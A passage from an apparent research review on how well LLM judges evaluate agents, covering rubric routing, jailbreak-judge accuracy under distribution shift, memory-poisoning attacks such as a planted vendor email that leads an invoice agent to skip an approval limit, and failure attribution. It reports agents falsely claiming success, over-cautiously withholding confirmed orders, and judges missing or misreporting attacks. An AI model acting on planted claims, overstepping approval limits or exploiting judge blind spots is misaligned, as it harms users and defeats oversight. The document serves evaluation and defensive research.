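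The explanation is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues give no counts for them and don't define "medium" or "low". It's also unclear what the judge has to do to catch a fault. Noticing the fault can't be enough, because the judge wrote notes about order confirmation in nearly half of the rounds that the researchers later examined, and they rate its detection of those faults as very low. A catch also can't require failing the round at the gate, since the gate caught none of the seven. If a catch means a failing score under a fitting criterion, the decline in the table partly reflects which criteria the rubric has.

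### Where the faults got lost

The system could lose a fault in three ways. The judge may fail to detect it, which calls for better input or a better model. The judge may detect it but have no category to record it in, which calls for a new rubric. Or the judge may record it somewhere the gate doesn't check, which a few lines of code would fix. Zhang and colleagues could start to separate these failures because they had kept the judge's notes. They sorted the notes from 220 rounds by keyword.

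| What the note describes | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Failed at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation and similar safeguards | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Cart contents and other state | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 121 | 0 |

The judge wrote a note on 125 of the 220 rounds. Of the 114 notes about confirmation or state, it filed 113 under brand voice, and all 220 rounds passed the gate. In an earlier set, 121 of 381 rounds failed the gate, all because the agent had returned no response. Another 144 rounds in that set had a response and a critical note from the judge, and all passed.

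So the headline 0% says almost nothing about what the model can perceive. A judge that spotted every fault would have scored 0% with this gate, and so would one that wrote its notes at random. The confidence interval of 0% to 14.3% is misleading for the same reason. It treats the 23 defects as 23 chances for the gate to catch something, but for a fault that neither crashes the agent nor breaks a fixed rule, the gate had no chance, and a thousand more defects would not have changed the result. (Nor can the usual statistical correction recover the true fault rate from a gate that flags nothing.)

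Zhang and colleagues say that the judge routinely detects faults, but they did not check its 125 notes against human labels, and there is some reason to suspect false alarms. The judge reported something in 125 of its 220 rounds, or 57%. Two annotators separately labeled a sample of 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One found faults in 15 rounds and the other in 9. Between them they marked 16 different rounds, or 20% of the sample. At that rate, 44 of the 220 rounds would be faulty, and at least 81 of the 125 notes would be false alarms.

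That estimate could be far too harsh, because the annotators also missed defects and the two sets of rounds may differ. In a companion paper, *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei describe a period when their team had made the agent too cautious about confirmations. In roughly half of the rounds from that period, the customer explicitly confirmed and the agent placed no order. The judge's 105 notes on confirmation cover 48% of its rounds. If those rounds date from the same period, most of the notes may be right. A program could settle the question without a judge by checking whether each explicit confirmation led to a call to the ordering function. The companion paper recommends such a check, but the company's test suite did not yet contain one.

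The rubric's part in this is also less certain than it seems from the count of 113 out of 114. Half of the 30 patterns from the three batches concern state, safeguards, recovery or safety, and the rubric has no category for these. But failing to place a confirmed order is arguably a failure to follow the customer's intent, which does have a category. The judge used brand voice for nearly everything, including both notes about knowledge and tools, which the researchers consider partly covered by intent. A keyword search also can't separate complaints about a missing order from complaints about the wording of a confirmation message, for which brand voice would be the right category.

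### Would more context or more categories help?

The ordering study doesn't show how often the judge failed to see a fault, partly because the paper describes the judge in one place as scoring the transcript and in another as scoring the final reply. Other studies have varied the judge's input directly.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined software that turns records of an agent's work into text for a judge. The software had dropped every tool call, which left 53 of the 60 steps under review blank. When the text ended at the step in question, Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of 30 faulty steps without the calls and 20 of 30 with them. The lower figure alone would have made the software's fault look like the model's. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged about as many faulty steps without the calls (22) as with them (19), but without them it also flagged 15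 of 30 correct steps, so it was often condemning steps whose content it couldn't see.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that showing a judge the source mattered more than which judge was used. They asked three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, whether claims were faithful to a source. The judges' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on faulty and on sound claims, was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it, where 0.5 is chance. These were mostly single answers rather than conversations, though, and a judge that has the whole conversation may still use it badly.

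Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave five judges complete customer-service conversations. In some, the agent had done what it said. In others, it claimed a success that the database contradicted, as an ordering agent would if it confirmed an order it hadn't placed. Advani scored each judge by the probability that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. Confident closing messages misled the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on the full conversation and 0.64 without the agent's final message. Supplying the official task requirements instead raised its score to 0.63. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others of about that age, and current models may do better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges of phone-operating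 agents can make a related mistake by relying too much on the final screenshot and missing evidence from earlier steps.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories to the rubric and letting them trigger the gate. They expect this to fix the labels but to recover few of the cross-turn faults that the judge misses, and they have not tested it. Even the labels may not improve much with a weak judge. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of conversations, with a single flaw planted in one conversation of each pair. Each judge had to pick the better conversation, the turn containing the flaw and the type of flaw from a list of seven. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used each label about as often as it should have. The weaker ones fell back on "evasion", and the worst overused it by 42 percentage points, although the right label was on the list.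 The ordering agent's judge may have used "brand voice" in the same way.

A judge can also identify an error and not count it in the score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two mathematics solutions that the judge scored too high even though it had identified the student's key error, so a new category would not have helped.

The delivery company DoorDash evaluates its ordering agent with a design much closer to what Zhang and colleagues recommend. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) describes a judge that scores whole sessions one criterion at a time. For each criterion, the judge receives the relevant part of the record, including tool calls where they matter, and first decides whether the criterion applies. One criterion is whether the agent carried out the customer's explicit changes to a shopping list, which the three-part rubric could not have expressed. The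 company tunes the judge's prompt to agree with human labels, but it publishes no precision or recall, so outsiders can't tell whether this judge catches more faults across turns.

### What applies to attacks on memory

A judge that scores turns one by one would pass both the invoice agent's payment to Northgate and a confirmation of the wrong coffee, because nothing looks wrong in either turn alone. The judge has to score at least a whole session at a time. If the agent read the vendor's email last week, the judge needs that session too, along with the tool calls that stored and retrieved the claim.

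Trimming a long record can remove a rule the judge needs. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of the judge's recall, but their method keeps the text closest to the claim under review. For a payment to Northgate, it might drop turn 1, where the user set the $500 limit without naming any supplier, and the judge would then have no rule to check the payment against.

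The rubric needs separate fields for whether the agent stored the planted claim, whether it retrieved the claim, whether it acted, and whether the act depended on the claim. Otherwise, a judge that detects the planted claim in memory has nowhere to record it when the agent then asks for approval. The routing data are also a reason to keep the judge's notes and trace some missed attacks from the notes to the final count, since a better model won't help if the attacks are lost in the code that adds up the results.

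The detection rates don't generalize, because they come from one agent and an unnamed judge, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose test scenarios that favored faults spanning several turns. They were also assessing their own product, and the 0 of 23 result rests on a single analyst. They had little to gain from making their own checks look bad, but the same small team supplied the agent, the test conversations and the standard of comparison.

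The ordering agent's faults also differ from a successful memory attack in that they usually involve a conflict between two parts of the conversation. For example, the customer accepted a flat white and the agent ordered a latte. A judge with the whole session can look for the conflict without working out what caused it. The reviewers did not re-run any conversation with a turn removed to find the cause. After a successful memory attack, the agent's action may be fully consistent with its memory. A judge that only checks whether the Northgate payment fits the stored note would pass it. To catch the attack, the judge has to recognize that a vendor has no authority to waive the user's rule by email.

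## Adversarial conversations: judges outside the data they were validated on

The office assistant and the ordering agent were not under attack. An attack makes judging harder because it changes the text the judge reads. Suppose a team checks its judge on 200 runs of the Northgate test in which the agent either pays or asks for approval, and the judge is right 90% of the time. A new attack might lead the agent to do something in between, such as scheduling the payment for next week and mentioning the approval rule in passing. The team can infer little from the 90% about how accurately the judge will score those runs. This problem is called distribution shift, which means that people are using a tool on data that differ from the data they checked it on.

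### From 90% accuracy to little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, measured how well judges score jailbreaks (attacks that get a chatbot to comply with a request it should refuse) when the data differs from what they were validated on. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five attack methods (direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). All the attacks were single-turn, and the models had no memory. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

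The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. All four are specialized safety classifiers from 2024 rather than general models such as Claude or GPT. The HarmBench classifier did far worse on the new outputs than on its own validation set, where Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured a precision of 84% and a recall of 97% on 596 human-labeled outputs.

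| Judge | What it scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Its own validation set | 90% |
| HarmBench classifier | Gemma 27B, direct prompting | 58% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 3.1 8B, direct prompting | 45% |
| Average of the four judges | All 100 requests | 57% |
| Average of the four judges | The 41 requests they scored best | 70% |

For the comparison by attack and model, the researchers used 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. (They give the average for all 100 requests as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.) Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. On outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one with a probability of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

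The researchers distinguish three kinds of shift: the attack may distort the output, the attacked model may write differently from the models in the validation set, and some topics may be harder to judge than others. The first two interact. For example, direct prompting was among the hardest attacks to judge on Llama 3.1 8B but considerably easier on Gemma 27B. This 13-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked it as an illustration and it is only about twice its standard error. The 2,746 outputs cover 20 combinations of model and attack, or about 137 each.

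Later work still supports the general point. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese-language answers and found that their reliability depended on the combination of topic and attack type. All seven missed most of the unsafe answers under one attack type. Under some others, one judge seemed to have excellent recall, but only because it also flagged nearly every safe answer. An average over attack types would have hidden both failures.

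The evidence on topics is weaker. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges scored most accurately raises their average accuracy by 13 points, to 70%, but some of that gain would appear even if all 100 requests were equally hard, because picking the best results after the fact also picks the luckiest. With about 27 outputs per request, luck could account for several of the 13 points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges handle explicit harms such as violence better than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, but it has no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency, not their accuracy. A payment that breaks an approval rule is probably closer to bad financial advice than to violence.

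### Only flagged outputs got a human label

The main result of the coin-flip study depends heavily on which outputs people labeled. The researchers first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, over everything the attacks had produced, and sent only the outputs it flagged to the human raters. They did this because most jailbreak attempts fail, Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and labeling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But the filter also removes nearly all the easy cases.

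In an invented set of 1,000 outputs, 900 are plain refusals and StrongREJECT flags the other 100 as harmful. A second judge recognizes every refusal and labels 55 of the flagged outputs correctly. Its accuracy is 95.5% on the full set and 55% on the flagged outputs, while a coin flip would score about 50% on either. The finding that judges do "close to random chance" in adversarial settings applies to outputs that another judge had already called harmful, so it does not show that these judges would do as badly on everything an attack produces.

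The fall from 90% to between 45% and 58% therefore mixes the effect of shift with the effect of the filter. With fairly little work, someone could separate them: run StrongREJECT over the 596 outputs from the original validation set, keep those it flags, balance the harmful and harmless cases, and measure the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on what remains. If its accuracy fell to 60% there too, most of the fall would come from the filter. The definition of harm may also explain some of the fall. The raters counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful and ignored whether the information would work, so a judge applying a narrower definition would lose accuracy here even if it interpreted every output correctly.

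The filter also excluded any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so no person reviewed them. The data therefore can't be used to measure StrongREJECT's recall, and they measure the other judges' recall only on attacks that StrongREJECT caught.

The data do show StrongREJECT's precision, but the paper's figures have to be sorted out first. In one place, the text gives the number of labels as 6,442, but the two batches, 2,370 from the researchers and 4,272 from hired raters, add up to 6,642. It also describes the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the sample and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Those percentages must be the wrong way round, because the paper reports that the number of outputs falls with each step from rating 1 to rating 5, and in that case the three harmful ratings can't cover more than three fifths of the sample.

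About 22% of the outputs StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, and the rest were false alarms. Leaving out the refusals doesn't distort this figure, because precision concerns only flagged cases, but the figure does depend on the mix of attacks and models that the researchers chose to label. It is still more troubling and more robust than the coin-flip result.

To also estimate how many attacks a judge missed, a team has to label a random sample of the runs it did not flag. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 Northgate runs, and people confirm 60 of those as successful attacks. They also label 90 of the 900 runs it did not flag and find 2 successful attacks. Each of those 90 runs represents 10, so the judge probably missed about 20 attacks and caught about 60 of 80, a recall of 75%. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only two missed attacks.

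*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an audit of this weighted kind. People counted 29.7% of responses as successful attacks, while the judge's false positives made up 25.9% of all responses and its false negatives 0.7%. Those figures imply that the judge marked about 55% of responses as successful, with a precision of 53% and a recall of 98%. Missed attacks were rare enough to ignore in this case, but the researchers had to check for them to know that.

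### False alarms that become successful attacks

Researchers often count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the attempts made on it. This rule turns a small error rate into a large one. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless output with probability α, and its errors are independent, then n harmless outputs will produce at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If a judge's false-positive rate (α) is 0.1%, a single attempt almost never produces a false alarm, but 1,000 attempts produce at least one 63% of the time, and 10,000 attempts nearly always do. An attack that makes thousands of attempts can therefore approach a measured success rate of 100% against a model that refuses every time.

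*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. In one of the paper's examples, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction can change the ranking only because precision differs between attacks. The office assistant's judge similarly had different error rates with and without memory. The correction doesn't count successful attacks that the judge missed, so the corrected rate is too low whenever there are any.

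The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being right, the chance that the attack worked at least once rises from 22% with one flag to 92% with ten. In practice the gain will be smaller, since a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request is likely to wrongly flag similar answers.

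False positives accumulate in the same way when a team tests many wordings of a planted claim in a memory attack. The office assistant's judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% on the memory-induced label. At that rate, a team that tried 20 wordings, none of which worked, and counted the scenario as broken after any flag would wrongly record a success about 89% of the time.

A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and these four often made the same ones. When exactly one of three judges was right, the fourth was right only 34% to 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

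*MT-JailBench* (2026) counted a multi-turn jailbreak as successful only if all three judges on a panel agreed. Reported success fell, as expected when all three must agree, but by different amounts for different attacks. The drop was largest for two attacks whose original papers had used permissive judges, so some of the apparent gap between attacks came from the scoring. The judges could also disagree because a model may give away something useful before refusing the final request. In *MultiBreak* (2026), another multi-turn benchmark, success rates from two recent judges (Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and GPT-OSS-safeguard-20B) differed by about 30% for the same attacks on two of the models.

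### When nobody tells the judge what the attacker wants

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker may not state the goal in any single message. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer it. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, each read 2,817 multi-turn jailbreak attempts, stated the attacker's goal in one sentence and gave a confidence level. GPT-4.1 then rated how similar each answer was to the goal on record, from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.66 or more as correct. They chose that cutoff because it best fitted human labels on 300 answers, where it had a precision of 82% and a recall of 97%.

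The models found the goal in 47% to 61% of the transcripts, even though the prompt identified each one as a jailbreak. They were also overconfident. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong 15% of the time and Qwen3-235B 48%.

Kim and colleagues write that accuracy is roughly 15 to 20 points lower on transcripts of five or six turns than on those of one or two, and recovers on longer ones. They attribute the drop to goals being scattered over more turns, which makes them harder to piece together, and the recovery to attackers restating the goal late in long conversations. But the results they report don't show this drop.

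| Turns in the transcript | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54% | 53% | 62% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 33% | 51% | 88% |
| Average of all six models | 50% | 44% | 57% | 87% |

All six models did 5 to 10 points better on transcripts of five or six turns than on those of one or two. They did worst at three or four turns, 1 to 13 points below their results on the shortest transcripts.

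The explanation could still fit this smaller dip and the jump that follows, but the transcripts came from three datasets whose average scores differ by far more than these changes. The models averaged 24% on attacks that a program had expanded from single requests and 81% on attacks written by people. If people wrote most of the longest transcripts, the jump at seven turns may have nothing to do with length. Comparing short and long transcripts within each dataset would show whether length matters. The study shows that hidden goals are hard to recover, but not that they get harder to recover with every turn.

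A judge may also flag an agent's action as harmful without identifying the attacker's goal, so recovering the goal and scoring the attack are separate tasks. Kim and colleagues recommend giving the judge the goal where possible. A team that stages a memory attack can do this because it wrote the planted claim, but a company monitoring a live agent usually doesn't know the goal. A judge that performs well in the staged test may therefore do worse on the live agent.

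### Stronger judges, whole conversations

General models from 2026 do much better than the classifiers in the coin-flip study, at least on some conversations. The best check is *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark for AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. One model played a user who tried to provoke a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation, and another played the companion. People labeled all 390 dialogues in the sample, regardless of any judge's verdict, so the sample avoids the filter problem. Three judges then scored the same dialogues. The last three columns give each judge's kappa against the human labels.

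| Model playing the companion | Unsafe, by people | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44.2% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.7% | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| All | 17.3% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Claude Sonnet 5 did very well. The published rates and kappas are consistent with about six false alarms and no missed cases in the whole sample. But 57 of the 67 unsafe dialogues came from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that fails often, so the overall kappas mostly measure how well each judge scores that model's dialogues.

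On the dialogues with Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-4o reported an unsafe rate of 5.5%, close to the human raters' 4.7%. But its kappa of 0.11 implies that it flagged seven dialogues and the human raters flagged six, with only one in common. Gemini, judging its own dialogues, seems to have caught two of the six. Six unsafe dialogues are too few to establish that Gemini favors itself, but the most recent models, which are the ones people want to test, produce the fewest unsafe cases for validating a judge.

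The same judge can have a very different error rate on a different set of conversations. Based on Liao and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe dialogues. In *AICompanionBench*, which applies the same 13 categories of harm to conversations shared by real users, it flagged 25% of the harmless ones. The prompts also differed, and looking for one target behavior may be easier than looking for 13. Whatever the cause, using the first study's rate to predict the second's would have underestimated it by a factor of about eight.

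*DailySafe* (November 2026) used a still newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on multi-turn conversations about everyday situations that included images. The judge's safety verdicts matched a manual check on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%), but the paper doesn't report precision or recall with that figure. The researchers also reviewed each disagreement. If they didn't review the agreements as closely, any label they changed could only have brought the human verdicts closer to the judge's, and errors made by both would have remained.

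The conversations most like a memory attack are those in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), where an agent acts over four turns and has to respect the limits of its authority throughout. Two people labeled each of 160 runs, and GPT-5.4 judged them. The two raters agreed on 128 runs, and GPT-5.4 contradicted both of them on 19 of those, about one in seven. Its overall agreement with individual raters was 78.1%, close to the 80.0% rate at which the raters agreed with each other, but this comparison makes the judge look more reliable than it is, because when two raters disagree on a yes-or-no label, the judge is bound to match one of them. People may well disagree more about memory attacks, which would leave fewer agreed labels to check a judge against.

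Judges have more trouble with longer records. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three judges (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) agreed well with annotators on narrow questions, such as whether a coding agent had read a file it shouldn't have. They did poorly at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined result. Attributing the Northgate payment to an email from an earlier session requires the same kind of tracking.

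Judges sometimes change their verdicts even on short texts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta, tested nine leading models on items chosen because judges were likely to be unsure. The models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a question or altered it in ways that added no information. Several studies cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have shown that text inside a transcript can also mislead the judge.

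Most of the judges with known error rates here flagged too much. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), however, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety events than human raters did in the same conversations. Safe handling of irreversible actions was among the measures on which the models and the raters differed most. Payments are often irreversible, and misses of this kind are easier to count when the judge's verdict can be compared with a record of what the agent executed.

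## Finding the responsible step by reading and by re-running

The payment record shows whether the office agent paid Northgate, but not which earlier turn led to the payment. Since 2025, researchers who debug agents have worked on the similar problem of using the log of a failed run to find the step responsible. The failures they study are ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Most of their methods use a judge to read the log, and a few re-run the agent with something changed.

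### Labels made by reading

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark consists of 184 logs of runs in which a multi-agent system failed to answer a question. In these systems, several language-model agents with different jobs, such as browsing the web or writing code, take turns on the same question. For 126 of the logs, a program had assembled a team of GPT-4o agents to suit the question, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

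An error is decisive, in their definition, if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with the mistaken action at step t replaced by a correct one. The error at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several errors qualify as the responsible step, the earliest is the right answer. Calling a step responsible, like saying that a payment depends on turn 2, is a claim about how a different run would have gone, but nobody ran the corrected versions. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the human labels and the judges' answers both come from inspecting logs.

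The definition is also unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means the system makes no further mistakes, almost any early mistake is decisive, because correcting it would usually make the run succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the system continue on its own from the corrected step. If it then makes a second mistake and fails anyway, the first mistake was not decisive.

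Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent and step at fault, gave a reason, and marked whether they were certain. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. When they voted on one another's uncertain logs, they initially disagreed in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on the pair. They discussed these logs until everyone was persuaded, then checked one another's labels for consistency. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Each log ended up with a single answer, even if two steps were equally defensible.

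### Where the 14% comes from

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of having a judge read a log:

- **Whole log:** the judge receives everything at once and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

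The judge was GPT-4o. It worked both with and without the correct answer to the original question, and the table averages the two.

| Method | Right agent, program-built teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, program-built teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
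| Binary search | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |

The paper's headline accuracy for naming the agent at fault is 53.5%, the average when GPT-4o read the whole log at once. Its headline accuracy for naming the step is 14.2%, the average for a different method, reading the log step by step. The 14.2% average gives the 58 Magentic-One logs as much weight as the 126 others, and guessing scores 11.6% on the same average. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculated in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step is right 12% of the time on the Magentic-One logs, which beats all three methods. So GPT-4o could often tell which agent was at fault but could rarely find the step.

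Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs. Combining two methods helped a little. When the judge first named an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once. When the judge only read the whole log, 43% of its answers fell within five steps of the label, which may be close enough for a programmer who will read the passage anyway. In the invoice example, though, an answer one turn off blames the user's honest remark instead of the vendor's email.

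### Results from 2026

Newer models do considerably better than the 2025 figure even with the old methods, but papers still quote that figure as current. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gave about 14% as the state of the art in June 2026. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reran all three methods in October with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table shows how often each method found the right step across all 184 logs, with the GPT-4o results recalculated so that every log counts equally.

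| Method | GPT-4o, 2025 | Three models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 10% | 15% to 18% |
| Step by step | 16% | 22% to 27% |
| Binary search | 16% | 32% to 38% |
| DeFA | | 49% to 53% |

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, first has the model work out which earlier steps each step took information from. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and where it went, and picks one step. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent overlooked an entry in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16. With GLM-5.2, it found the right step in 52.7% of logs and the right agent in 72.3%, which appears to be the best result so far on the full benchmark.

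The strongest general models come close to this with prompting alone. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the program-built logs and 36% of the Magentic-One logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46% and 39%. Judging by the percentages, they scored only 63 program-built logs and 28 Magentic-One logs, so Opus's 39% is 11 logs. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 32% and 19% in the step-by-step tests by Jin and colleagues. Their own system, which learns from labeled failures to score a model's internal activations, reached 45% and 33%.

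A good judge in late 2026 agrees with the human label on about half of the short logs and a third or more of the long ones. The rate on long logs is several times what it was in 2025, but someone who acted on the judge's answer would still look at the wrong step about half the time.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models encode more information than their answers show. When prompted, Qwen 7B named the right step in 11% to 14% of the program-built logs, but a simple classifier reading its activations found the right step in 48%. But the classifier was trained on the benchmark's own labels, so its accuracy may partly reflect the annotators' habits.

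### What the labels reward

A judge can score poorly because it answers a different question from the annotators. Naagarajan and Streif studied failures on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers and a database shows whether it succeeded. They used replay to look for an action that made the customer's goal impossible to reach. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained one. In the rest, the agent stopped too early, and by convention the label marked the point where it stopped, usually the last step. On three of their sets of runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than this rule because it tended to pick an earlier root cause. When the researchers told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, about the convention, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%.

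Attacks have the same ambiguity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest point at which a run went off course from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the invoice example, the run goes off course when the agent stores the vendor's claim, but asking for approval at turn 5 would still have prevented the violation. A judge that names turn 5 is wrong only if its prompt specified the earliest point.

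Errors that researchers plant are much easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 91% of runs from Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When whose makers injected a single error into each run, but in only 27% of the natural failures in the TraceElephant benchmark. Part of the gap may come from the amount of training data (6,257 failures for Who&When Pro and 218 for TraceElephant). But DeFA, which has no such training stage, also scored much higher on Who&When Pro (80%) than on Who&When (53%).

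RecordRoute contains no language model. It ranks steps by their words and character sequences, using weights learned from labeled examples. If this method finds nine out of ten planted errors, the errors probably leave recognizable wording in the steps. Tests of memory attacks also plant the cause of the failure, often by filling in templates, so a judge could do well on them by recognizing the template.

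### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method gets its answer from new runs of the agent instead of a judge's reading. It works as follows:

1. Record the run, including everything the agent had in front of it before each action.
2. Choose a step and keep everything before it as it was.
3. Change the step. The tool can let the agent decide again from the same position, force a particular action, replace what a tool returned, edit the history, or switch to another model.
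4. Let the agent continue to the end many times, since each continuation may turn out differently.
5. Score every outcome, preferably with a fixed rule such as "a refund went out", and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original result, with a confidence interval.

To find the responsible step, the tool has the agent decide again at each step of the run. When the agent decides again at step 1, it also decides again at every later step, so a harmless first step will seem to matter only because the agent gets another chance at the bad decision in step 3. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation.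 The point of commitment is the decision to refund the order, rather than the call that issued the refund.

For memory attacks, letting the agent decide again can miss the cause. If the office agent stores the vendor's claim every time it reads the email, a new decision at that step changes nothing, so the step seems to have no effect even though the attack works. The tester has to replace the email with a harmless one, which the tool allows but its standard search does not do.

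The point of commitment can also depend on the number of runs. If the agent pays 90% of the time given the note and the user's remark, a fresh decision at turn 5 avoids the payment in one run out of ten. With 20 runs, the confidence interval for that effect will usually include zero, but with 100 runs it almost certainly won't, and turn 5 will then be the point of commitment.

Shah tested the search on a small simulated three-step process, not a language-model agent. The middle step was known to determine the outcome, and the search found it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that the method has passed only two such tests and that Shah does not report how often its replays reproduce the original actions.

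### When either turn is enough

The second test covers causes that work together, and the invoice example shows why these need separate treatment. Suppose someone re-runs the agent many times with only turn 2 (the vendor's email), only turn 3 (the user's remark), both, or neither. The rates in this example are invented.

| Turns present | Runs in which the agent pays without asking |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 90% |
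| 2 only | 88% |
| 3 only | 85% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing only turn 2 from the full conversation lowers the rate from 90% to 85%, and removing only turn 3 lowers it from 90% to 88%. These drops add up to 7 percentage points, but removing both turns lowers the rate by 80 points.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole 80 points between the turns. Imagine adding the turns one at a time and noting how much each raises the payment rate when it arrives. A turn's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With two turns there are two orders, so if v(S) is the payment rate when the turns in S are present,

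φ₂ = ½ [v(2) − v(none)] + ½ [v(2 and 3) − v(3)] = ½ (88 − 10) + ½ (90 − 85) = 41.5

φ₃ = ½ [v(3) − v(none)] + ½ [v(2 and 3) − v(2)] = ½ (85 − 10) + ½ (90 − 88) = 38.5

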